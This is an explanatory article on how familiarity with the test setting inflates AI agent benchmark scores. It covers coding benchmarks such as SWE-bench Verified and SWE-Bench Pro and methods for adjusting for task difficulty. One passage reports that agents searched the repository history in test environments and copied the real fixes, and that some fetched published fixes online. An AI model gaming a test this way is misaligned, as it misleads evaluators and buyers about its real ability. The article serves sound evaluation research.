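# Home-environment advantage in demonstrations of AI agent capability

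## What home advantage means and how it is measured

In tests of AI agents, home advantage is the part of a score that comes from familiarity with the test setting and would disappear in an unfamiliar setting of equal difficulty. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract games without instructions, when it played through the benchmark's neutral software, and 99.9% through software that used OpenAI's own features for handling long conversations. Companies buy agents and governments write rules for them based on such scores, and many of these agents are then used in settings their developers never saw. A score from a familiar setting may overstate how well an agent will perform there, while a score from a bare, unfamiliar setting may understate how well it could perform after some preparation.

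### Basic terms

An agent is a language model plus software that lets it act over many steps, such as opening a file, running a command, looking at the result and deciding what to do next. That software is the harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, and it consists of prompts, tools, memory and control logic. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes the harness as sitting between the model and the outside world, where it turns incoming information into a form the model can process and the model's output into actions. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a code repository, a website, a game, a computer desktop or a workplace.

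A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of grading them, and an agent's pass rate is the share of those tasks it solves. Differences between pass rates are in percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 60% is 20 points. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A vendor can therefore raise a score by changing only the harness.

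A held-out set consists of tasks that nobody who builds or tunes the agent sees until the final test. It guards against overfitting, which is improvement on the tuning tasks that does not carry over to new ones. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that overfitting is a greater threat to agent benchmarks than contamination, which is the appearance of test tasks or answers in a model's training data. Agent benchmarks tend to have only a few hundred tasks, and a developer can program knowledge of them directly into the agent. In principle, a lookup table could score 100% on many of these benchmarks.

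A home environment is one that the agent's builders knew, prepared, trained on or chose before the test. An unfamiliar environment is one that played no part in building, training or tuning the agent. Both definitions cover what the builders know as well as what the model has seen. This distinction goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which uses "system-centric generalization" for the ability to handle situations new to the system and "developer-aware generalization" for the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer. For example, if an engineer studies a few hundred images and writes fixed rules for sorting them, every image is new to the program in the system-centric sense, because the program has learned from none. A fair test of the rules still needs images that the engineer never looked at.

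### Where familiarity enters

Familiarity can reach a score by at least seven routes.

- Training data: the model may have read the tasks, or their solutions, before the test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that public test material can also enter retrieval systems, prompt libraries and repeated rounds of development.
- Preparation of the environment: builders can document a repository, repair its tests and install the right tools before the agent arrives.
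- The harness: its prompts and tools can encode how one particular website or game works.
- The training environment: an agent that practises in a copy of a website learns the quirks of that site along with general skill.
- Choice of tasks: whoever stages a test can pick tasks that suit the agent, or drop some that do not. Kapoor and colleagues found that the developers of two agents, LATS and STeP, had removed one and eight tasks respectively from the benchmarks they reported on.
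- Grading: the same two evaluations marked some failed tasks as correct. A grader can also demand a detail that appears in the original solution and nowhere in the task description, which favours an agent that has seen the solution.
- The human comparison group: an agent looks stronger beside engineers who are new to a codebase than beside the people who wrote it.

### The raw drop and the adjusted drop

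The simplest measure compares the agent's score S in the two settings:

raw drop = S(home) − S(away)

The trouble is that the away tasks may simply be harder. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) puts this in a formula. Give every task a difficulty z between 0 and 1. Let s(z) be the agent's expected performance at difficulty z, and let ν describe how the benchmark's tasks spread over the range of difficulties. The benchmark score is then

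S = ∫ s(z) dν(z)

that is, performance at each difficulty, weighted by how many tasks have that difficulty. Familiarity raises the curve s. A harder set of tasks shifts ν. Either can produce the same raw drop, and the two scores alone do not reveal which one did. The paper's survey of 25 benchmarks in seven domains found mismatched difficulty to be widespread.

A raw drop in score can be badly misleading. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared question-answering models' scores on published questions with their scores on paraphrases of them. Xiao and Cheng expected a model that had memorised the originals to do worse on the new wording. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, even the clean models lost about 21 points, as much as models deliberately trained on the test, because the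 paraphrases were harder for all of them. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the clean models' loss. Across their four benchmarks, this gave an average inflation of 18.7 points for models trained on leaked test questions and −1.2 for models trained only on the legitimate practice questions.

The same subtraction works for agents. It needs a reference solver, which may be a group of people or another agent, that is equally familiar with both settings:

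adjusted drop = [S(home) − S(away)] for the agent − [S(home) − S(away)] for the reference solver

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Invented pass rates | Home | Away | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Reference solver | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

The raw drop from home to away tasks is 25 points. The reference solver has no home environment, but its score also drops by 15 points, so the away tasks are probably harder. Subtracting this drop from the raw drop gives an adjusted drop of 10 points, which is the estimate of home advantage.

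*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) applies a more elaborate version of this correction to language models. It runs 20 reference models on an original benchmark and a comparable second one, then fits a curve that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the second. The gap between the measured and predicted scores estimates the inflation. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 72% on the original and 60% on the second benchmark, a difference of 12 points. Because the original is harder, the curve predicts a score of only 37% on it, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Differences in difficulty can therefore hide a home advantage as well as create the appearance of one.

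### Where the correction fails

Plain subtraction works only if harder tasks lower every solver's score by the same number of points, which cannot hold near the ends of the scale. An agent that solves 4% of tasks at home can drop by at most four points, and a reference solver that scores 99% in both settings may have found one much harder even though its score did not change. The same problem arises for single tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) ran two coding agents on 15 shared tasks and found six that were borderline for exactly one of them. If an agent always passes or always fails a task, its results on that task cannot show any effect of the setting, and which tasks those are depends on the agent.

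The assumption matters in the middle of the scale too. Xiao and Cheng use the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing in which the chance of success depends on the solver's ability minus the task's difficulty. Under that model, an increase in difficulty divides every solver's odds of success by the same factor. In the invented example, if all tasks within a setting are equally hard, the reference solver's odds fall from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 1. Dividing the agent's home odds of 4 to 1 by the same factor of three gives 4 to 3, or a pass rate of about 57%. The agent's away score of 55% is only two points below that, so most of the ten-point home advantage disappears. An adjusted drop deserves more trust if it also appears when calculated with odds.

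Often no suitable reference solver exists. Xiao and Cheng first looked for clean models, meaning ones whose training had ended before a benchmark came out. In a set of 12 models, they found none for 9 of 11 benchmarks. A larger set of 69 did not help, because the clean models in it were few, old and weak, and on one mathematics benchmark two ways of averaging the results gave effects in opposite directions.

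People are easier to match on familiarity, since engineers who have worked in neither of two codebases are equally new to both. But people and machines may not find the same things hard. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test set for the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, built by closely following the original procedure. Models' accuracy was 11% to 14% lower on the new set. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues) later reported that trained human labellers did equally well on both sets. If those labellers are the reference solver, the adjusted drop is as large as the raw one. Yet Recht and colleagues had evidence against overfitting to the old test, because models that had improved on it improved even more on the new one. An adjusted drop can therefore include any difference between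 settings that makes the task harder for the machine but not for the reference solver.

Two substitutes are available when there is no reference solver. The first, used in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), is to predict a task's difficulty before any agent attempts it, then subtract that prediction from the difficulty agents actually encountered. A negative result means the task was easier than predicted, which is the effect familiarity would have. A poor prediction can also produce a negative result, so the method is better for choosing tasks to inspect than for measuring home advantage.

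The other substitute is to compare tasks of similar difficulty. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published scientific findings, did this for 40 tasks, separating findings published before the model's training data ended from later ones. The agent OpenHands, running on GPT-5, scored 61.8 on the older easy tasks and 61.6 on the newer ones. On medium tasks the figures were 38.6 and 31.7, and on hard tasks 18.2 and 22.5. The agent did not score consistently higher on older findings, but the margins on these scores were as wide as 23 points, so a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed.

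Chance also limits how precisely home advantage can be measured. An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even when nothing has changed. Rerunning the same model and harness on the same tasks shows how large this variation is. If scores from reruns at home spread over six points, chance alone could explain a five-point drop away from home. Researchers often publish scores without accounting for this variation. Kapoor and colleagues ran agent evaluations five times and found that many reported accuracies were higher than the best of their five runs. Differences of a few points are also common in comparisons of harnesses. *Harness or Model?* (2026) cites work by Vats and Golev in which the same model's score varied by 0 to 8 points across three harnesses on 50 tasks, and only the largest gap was distinguishable from zero.

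Adjusting for difficulty makes the estimate noisier because it combines four uncertain scores instead of two. Suppose each score in the invented example comes from 100 tasks, each attempted once. If the four errors are independent, the adjusted drop of 10 points has a standard error of about 8 points. The standard error should be somewhat smaller because the agent and the reference solver attempt the same tasks, but an experiment of this size still could not rule out a home advantage of zero.

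Inflated scores can still rank systems correctly. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public language models on the original and the paraphrased questions and found almost the same order, with no model moving more than three places. They attribute this to contamination that most models shared. In their simulation, which gave only half the models an advantage, the ranking changed little until that advantage reached about 16 points. Agents may be more exposed to unequal advantages than those models were, because a repository or harness can be familiar to only one of the agents being compared.

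### How unfamiliar a held-out set is

Even unseen tasks can be set in a familiar environment. Kapoor and colleagues propose that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out tasks used to test it should differ from those its builders used. They distinguish four levels of generality and checked 17 agent benchmarks against them, counting a benchmark as adequate if it had a suitable held-out set or its makers planned one.

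| What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Adequate benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples of a different kind, such as a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Their scheme has no separate level for new environments, but later work adds one. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, treats performance on the same task across structurally different environments as a separate form of generality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that builders should test agents in environments and on tasks that were not used in training. The useful levels for home advantage are new tasks of the same kind, new environments and new domains.

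*DarwinX* (2026) tests a harness on new tasks of the same kind as those used to tune it. An automatic search improved the harness on 94 command-line tasks. With the harness then frozen, the agent solved 28 of 41 tasks that the search had not used. This is good evidence against memorised answers but little evidence about performance in other environments, because all 135 tasks belong to one family of terminal settings. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) provides a broader test by holding back some tasks from each benchmark used for tuning and adding five benchmarks that the first stage of tuning never used.

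To check that its tasks were unseen, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark set in codebases meant to be unfamiliar, compared them with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets. It found no duplicates, though a minority of tasks involve the same software component as a public task. Having an outside body hold the test data can also keep tasks unseen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme of this kind, initially for models that handle images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

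### Overstatement or elicitation

People who agree on the size of a home advantage can still disagree about what it means. Many regard it as an overstatement of capability, and STeP supports their view. In 2024 this web agent led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, with a score of 35.8%, more than ten points above the next agent. Kapoor and colleagues found that its developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's own tasks. For example, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, the agent added a set ending to the site's web address. Such a rule stops working when a site changes its address format, and a long task may depend on dozens of similar rules. Kapoor and colleagues did not run STeP on other websites, but they expect its accuracy there would be drastically lower, in which case the leaderboard would have misled a company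 using it to choose a web agent.

Others regard preparation as legitimate elicitation, which means setting up an agent so that it shows the most it can do. Users also write instructions, connect tools and tidy up code before an agent starts, so a test without this preparation measures a situation few of them will be in. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability, roughly, as something a system would usually succeed at if it tried, barring unfavourable background conditions, and a clumsy harness is plausibly one of those conditions. Help can make a large difference. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's score on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. The score from an unprepared setting may therefore mislead anyone who needs to know whether an agent could do serious harm.

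Even critics of home results accept part of this argument. *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues for testing on novel problems, but calls task-specific performance an appropriate measure when the only aim is to handle the task as specified. Kapoor and colleagues say that STeP's design makes sense for its developers' purpose of building reusable procedures for tasks known in advance. ARC Prize publishes both kinds of score for ARC-AGI-3 because scores from a common minimal harness allow a fair comparison between models, while scores with a provider's own features show how well one model can do with the tools made for it.

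Much of the disagreement is about whether a user could repeat the preparation somewhere else, and how much effort that would take. OpenAI's features for preserving a model's reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations are general aids that contain nothing about any particular game. STeP's rule for profile pages is useful only on sites that build their addresses the same way. Most preparation falls between these two, and buyers can judge it if the vendor reports how many hours it took and whether the people doing it had seen the test tasks.

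## Public code a model has seen and private code it has not

Most tests of coding agents use open-source software. Language models are trained on much of the same software, so an agent may be tested on a repository that was in its training data.

### How a public repository becomes familiar

A public repository holds its current code and a record of every past change. Its pages on a site such as GitHub also hold users' reports of faults (issues), proposed fixes (pull requests) and the discussion around them. For example, a user may report that a login function queries the database needlessly, and a maintainer may then fix it, add a test for the new behaviour and mention the change in the release notes. AI companies later gather this material as training data. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-Bench Pro* that widely used repositories with permissive licences are prime candidates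 for inclusion.

A benchmark maker then turns the same issue into a task by restoring the repository to its state just before the fix, giving the agent the issue, and running the maintainer's tests on the agent's code. The agent sees only the old version, but its model may have been trained on the fixed one. That training may help the agent pick the right file or reproduce the fix itself.

A model may also remember a detail that the tests require and the task description omits. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. The tests for one task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

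An agent can also look up the answer. Some agents with web access have fetched published fixes, and others have found fixes in the repository's history because the test setup left later changes on disk. Searching the history doesn't require the model to have seen the code before, so it can also work in a private repository.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tested whether models remember file locations. Models saw the text of an issue but not the repository, and had to name the path of the file with the bug. The best accuracy was 76% on tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark and 53% on tasks from repositories outside it. The gap suggests that models remembered some of the SWE-bench files, but it isn't adjusted for differences between projects, and file names may be easier to guess in some than in others. The outside repositories were also public, so some of the 53% may come from memory too. The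 models tested are now old, and finding the file is only the first step in fixing a bug.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. It became the standard measure of coding agents, and AI developers quoted their scores on it when they released new models. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

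The first was that many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description did not mention. Others checked for features outside the description, because the original pull request had fixed several issues and the task described only one.

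That percentage amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI considered them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Yet Morph, which sells services for coding agents, lists a developer-reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed 25, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. Memory of the original fixes would explain this. A strong model might also infer some of the unstated details from the surrounding code.

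The second reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out anything they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one Django task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and fix from little more than its ID. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed them.

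These examples prove that all three models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized or how many points this added to its score. It found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, because they had information needed to pass the underspecified tests. Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

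### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, had released it in September 2025 with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Source of the code | Access to the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open source | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Open source | Scale AI |
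| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code from startups | Scale AI |

The open-source repositories all have copyleft licences, such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on the code. But the code is still online, and a developer could ignore the licence and collect it. OpenAI's contamination check found some memorisation of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, though less often than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. For the commercial set, Scale AI approached startups and bought their repositories.

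In its launch announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Scale AI reported that most leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best scored about 23% on the public set of SWE-Bench Pro. This drop is weak evidence that the models relied on memory of the older tasks, because the new tasks are much larger. Their reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 older tasks require changing only one or two lines.

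The public and commercial sets are easier to compare because Scale AI built both by the same method. The table below gives launch scores for two models and 2026 scores for four others, including two versions of Meta's Muse Spark. The 2026 public scores come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, and the 2026 commercial scores come from a copy that Morph made on September 14, 2026. The 2026 models all ran in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple harness, on both sets. The last column gives the odds of success on public code divided by the odds on commercial code.

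| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (launch) | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points | 1.36 |
| GPT-5 (launch) | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 points | 1.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points | 1.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points | 1.50 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points | 1.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points | 1.88 |

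Muse Spark 1.1 led both leaderboards, and every model did worse on the private code. Other pairs of scores are less comparable. Morph's table lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on the public set and 9.1% on the commercial set. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page shows that the public score comes from a run with up to 250 turns and no cost limit, while the commercial score dates from the launch, when runs apparently stopped after 50 turns. GPT-5's public score rose from about 23% to 41.8% with the looser limits and apparently a higher reasoning setting, so differences in setup can easily outweigh the effect of private code.

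### Faults found in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. By then the best public score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers assisted by AI agents then judged 200 of them broken, while a separate team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

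Many of the faults were the same as in SWE-bench Verified, including tests that required unstated details. Some tests were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes. OpenAI's figures cover only the public set. If the commercial set has a larger share of overly strict tests, agents would score lower there even if they were equally unfamiliar with both sets.

Another fault let agents copy the answers. Morph describes a report from March 2026 that the test environments contained each repository's full history, including the real fix. An agent could search that history for a function named in the task and print the finished code. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 21 of 100 tasks in mini-swe-agent. The company Datacurve later reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had copied fixes this way on more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed, but did not flag GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

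The independent firm Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a scientific model, kept the benchmark but altered its environment so that agents could not read the answers. The maintainers of mini-swe-agent closed the report within a week. Scale AI has not said which version of the harness produced its leaderboard scores, so copying may have inflated some of them.

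In September 2026, Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2, with 642 rechecked public tasks. Agents now work offline, and their code is graded in a fresh copy of the environment. Scale Labs lists scores of 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 99.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in mini-swe-agent. On a subset of especially hard tasks, they scored 98.0% and 92.2%. These agents can pass the tests on nearly every public task, although maintainers might still reject some of their patches.

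Neither model appears in Morph's copy of the commercial leaderboard, where the top score is 51.5%. That score and the 99.4% come from different models on different generations of the benchmark, so the gap between them is not a like-for-like comparison. It is therefore unknown how much lower the strongest current agents would score on the startups' code.

### Familiarity or harder code

The four 2026 models in the table scored an average of 10.2 points lower on private code than on public code. Chance explains some of the variation among them. Based on the leaderboards' 95% margins, Claude Opus 4.6's drop is 4.8 points, give or take 7, so it could be zero. GPT-5.4's drop is 15.7 points, give or take 7, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

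Those margins are calculated as if every task were independent, but tasks from the same repository tend to be similarly difficult. Scale AI found repositories where every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, and others where some models solved more than half. One set has only 11 repositories and the other only 18, so a different selection could change the gap by several points.

Engineers new to all of these repositories could serve as the reference solver for an adjusted drop, but Scale AI's leaderboards list only AI models. A model that had never seen the public repositories would also work, but outsiders cannot check what closed models were trained on.

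One agent can stand in as a reference for another. If Claude Opus 4.6 is the reference for GPT-5.4, the calculation is

adjusted drop = 15.7 − 4.8 = 10.9 points

The same comparison using odds gives 11.0 points, so the result does not depend on the scale. The comparison subtracts Claude Opus 4.6's loss from GPT-5.4's, which removes the home advantage entirely if it is the same for both models.

Even this difference is uncertain. Its margin is about 10 points, and these two models differ the most of the four, so chance has probably exaggerated it. If the repository histories in the commercial environments also contained later changes, Claude Opus 4.6 could have copied fixes there too, which would raise its private score and make its drop look small.

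The public tasks have been online since September 2025, so models trained after that had more opportunity to learn the answers. If they did, the gap between scores on public and private code should have grown. The average gap did grow in points, from 6.6 at launch to 10.2 in 2026, but scores near the bottom of the scale have less room to fall. The odds ratio hardly changed, with a geometric mean of 1.53 at launch and 1.51 in 2026. Six models are too few to be conclusive, but this is some evidence that leaked answers are not the main cause of the gap. Either harder private code or long-standing familiarity with the public repositories would produce a steady ratio.

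Scale AI's publications interpret the gap in different ways. The launch announcement treats the commercial set as a measure of "true generalization" and the drop as evidence that models are worse at novel problems. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of navigating enterprise code, which could lower scores even if no model had seen either set. A reasonable estimate is that agents of that generation scored ten points lower on the commercial set, but how much of that drop was due to home advantage is unknown.

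The held-out set could help separate these explanations because its code is open source, like that of the public set, but its tasks are secret. A drop in scores from the public to the held-out tasks would suggest leaked answers, while a further drop on the commercial set would suggest that something about private code lowers scores. Scale AI is keeping the held-out set for internal checks and does not plan to post the results on its public leaderboards.

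### Unpublished code and recent issues

*IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 80 tasks in eight repositories that were never published, so the code could not have been in any training data. The agents had tools like those in AI-assisted code editors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 87.5% of the tasks on its first attempt. GPT-5.2 solved 85% on its first attempt and 95% within five.

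Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6% on SWE-Bench Pro's public set and 44 points higher on IDE-Bench, whose code it had never seen. The IDE-Bench tasks are probably easier, and the different harness may also have helped. These scores therefore cannot measure home advantage, but they show that agents could already complete many ordinary programming tasks without any memory of the repository.

New code can still use familiar languages and tools. On IDE-Bench's Python repository, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task within five attempts. Success rates were lowest on a repository built with Javalin, a framework for Java web applications. Models may have seen fewer examples of Javalin, or the ten tasks in that repository may be harder.

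*SWE-bench-secret* (Kio, 2024) collected 457 tasks from three popular public repositories and kept the tasks secret. Kio tested two agents running on GPT-4o on 58 of them. SWE-agent had solved 18.33% of tasks on a public benchmark but solved one of the 58 secret tasks (1.72%). AutoCodeRover's rate fell from 19.00% to 3.45% (two tasks).

The dates of the tasks are evidence against memorisation as the cause of these large drops. Half of the tasks came from 2022 and 2023, when their fixes could have entered GPT-4o's training data, and half came from 2024. An agent relying on memory should do better on the older half, but the two agents' only successes were on tasks from 2024. The comparison is weak because nearly all the 2024 tasks came from one repository and Kio took the older ones from the other two. Kio had also not yet had engineers verify the tasks, so harder or faulty tasks could account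 for much of the drop.

Other benchmarks avoid known answers by continually adding recent issues. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) names two of them, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, which use software agents to help collect issues and set up test environments. If an issue is newer than a model's training data, the model cannot have memorised its fix. But the training data may include older versions of the repository, so the model's score may not carry over to a private codebase. To measure how much memorised fixes raise scores, a benchmark would also need older issues of equal difficulty from the same repositories.

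### An unfamiliar programming language

The strongest result against a large home advantage comes from MoonBit, a new programming language with little public code. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose it for *SWE-AGI* because models would have few existing programs to copy. In each of their 22 tasks, an agent must build a complete program, such as a YAML parser or a WebAssembly decoder, from its official specification. The work requires 1,000 to 10,000 lines of core code, which they estimate would take an experienced developer weeks or months.

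An agent starts with the specification, a tenth of the tests and a fixed list of functions to write. It can submit its program repeatedly, learning each time whether it passes the hidden tests. Running in OpenAI's Codex harness, gpt-5.3-codex solved 19 of the 22 tasks, or 86.4%. Apart from chance variation between runs, the move from a familiar language to MoonBit therefore lowered its score by at most three tasks, or 14 percentage points.

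The results for other models are consistent with a larger effect. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved ten. Zhang and colleagues tried six other models on the six easiest tasks, and most solved no more than two. Without results for the same tasks in a language such as Python, it is impossible to tell whether these models struggled with MoonBit or with building large programs. Even gpt-5.3-codex did much worse on the hard tasks than on the easy ones.

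Only part of the setting was unfamiliar. Formats such as YAML and HTML have public specifications and many open-source implementations in other languages, so a model may already be able to design a parser for them and need only write it in MoonBit. MoonBit's compiler is also fast and catches many errors before the program runs, which makes some mistakes easier to correct. A company's private codebase may use a familiar language but have undocumented rules and few tests, so success in MoonBit does not guarantee success there.

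## Repositories prepared for the agent

A company's engineers can document unwritten rules and add missing tests before an agent starts work. This turns an unfamiliar codebase into a home environment without changing the model. The benefit of such preparation varies widely. A general description of the repository adds little to an agent's pass rate, but without a working installation the agent may be unable to run its code at all.

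### What preparation gives an agent

The easiest preparation is an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads when a session begins. It contains what an engineer would explain to a new colleague, such as the command that runs the tests. Without the file, an agent must work this out from the code and may pick a different tool from the one the team uses. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents ran uv, a program for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not.

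Longer documentation covers design decisions and plans that would otherwise exist only in chat threads or people's memories. A skill is a folder of instructions for one type of job, sometimes with scripts, which the agent opens when that job comes up.

Fast tests let an agent check each change and try again. If the full test suite is slow, a warning can help. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* includes a repository whose instruction file contains a warning that the full suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The comparison covered only five tasks, so chance may explain the difference.

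Strict rules about code structure give the agent another kind of feedback. The team decides which parts of the code may depend on which, and a linter (a program that checks code without running it) immediately reports violations. Without such rules, an agent may copy a bad pattern and get no warning.

Coding benchmarks usually supply a container, a packaged system with the right software already installed, so the agent can run the code immediately. *FeatureBench* (2026), a test of adding features to software, uses installation commands written by hand in about three minutes per repository, on the grounds that an agent searching for them itself would make more errors. Internal search tools matter most in very large codebases, where a plain text search returns too many matches.

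### OpenAI's repository for Codex

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI began building an internal software product under the rule that people would write none of the code. Codex wrote all of it, including the tests, the documentation and the first AGENTS.md. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) is the team's account of the first five months.

Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo attributes to missing tools and structure rather than the model. When Codex failed at a task, the engineers asked what it lacked and had Codex add that to the repository. They began with one large instruction file, but it crowded out the task and soon went out of date. Its replacement is about 100 lines long and points to a folder of design documents, product specifications and work plans. Automatic checks look for outdated or unlinked documents, and a recurring Codex task proposes corrections.

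The engineers also let Codex start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser's developer tools, and search its logs and performance data. If an engineer asks for startup to take less than 800 milliseconds, Codex can measure whether it does. The code for each business area has six layers, and dependencies between them may run in only one direction. Linters enforce this, and their error messages explain how to fix violations. The team preferred established technologies, partly because they appear more often in models' training data.

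After five months the repository held about a million lines of code. A team that grew from three engineers to seven had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, and the product had hundreds of users inside OpenAI. By then Codex could reproduce a bug, fix it, check the fix in the running application and merge the change from a single prompt. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

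Nobody built the same product by hand or ran Codex in an unprepared copy of the repository, so these figures do not show how much the preparation contributed. It is also unclear how much work the preparation took, because the same engineers prepared the repository and directed the product work. They spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they automated that too. Lopopolo warns that Codex's ability to complete a feature by itself "should not be assumed to generalize without similar investment". The preparation was also easier in a repository that started empty. A company with a ten-year-old codebase would have to impose the layers on code that people wrote without them.

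Newer agents can build a project from scratch with less help. *Zero2Repo* (2026) gives an agent a product specification and an empty directory, and GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, completed 15 of 17 projects. But the benchmark covers only the initial construction, so it does not test whether an agent could keep a million lines of code well organized without checks like OpenAI's.

### Instruction files with and without

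Gloaguen and colleagues measured the value of instruction files on two sets of Python tasks. One set has 300 tasks from popular repositories that had no such file, and the other has 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written one. Four agents attempted every task without a file and then with a model-generated one. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own files.

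| Instruction file | Tasks | Average change in pass rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 300, popular repositories | −0.5 points | 0.87 |
| Written by a model | 138, lesser-known repositories | −2.0 points | 0.37 |
| Written by developers | 138, lesser-known repositories | +2.4 points | 0.21 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect, so all three changes could easily be due to chance. But the developers' files did significantly better than the model's (p = 0.038). Model-written files raised the cost per task by 20% to 23%, because agents followed the instructions and did more testing and searching. Descriptions of the repository's layout did not help agents find the right code. Agents took about the same number of steps with or without the file to reach code that the real fix had changed.

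This design may understate how much an instruction file helps a company. A model had rewritten the descriptions of the 138 tasks to specify the expected behaviour precisely, which supplied some of the information that an instruction file could provide. Models can also use Python's common tools well without instructions, and passing tests is weak evidence that code follows a team's conventions.

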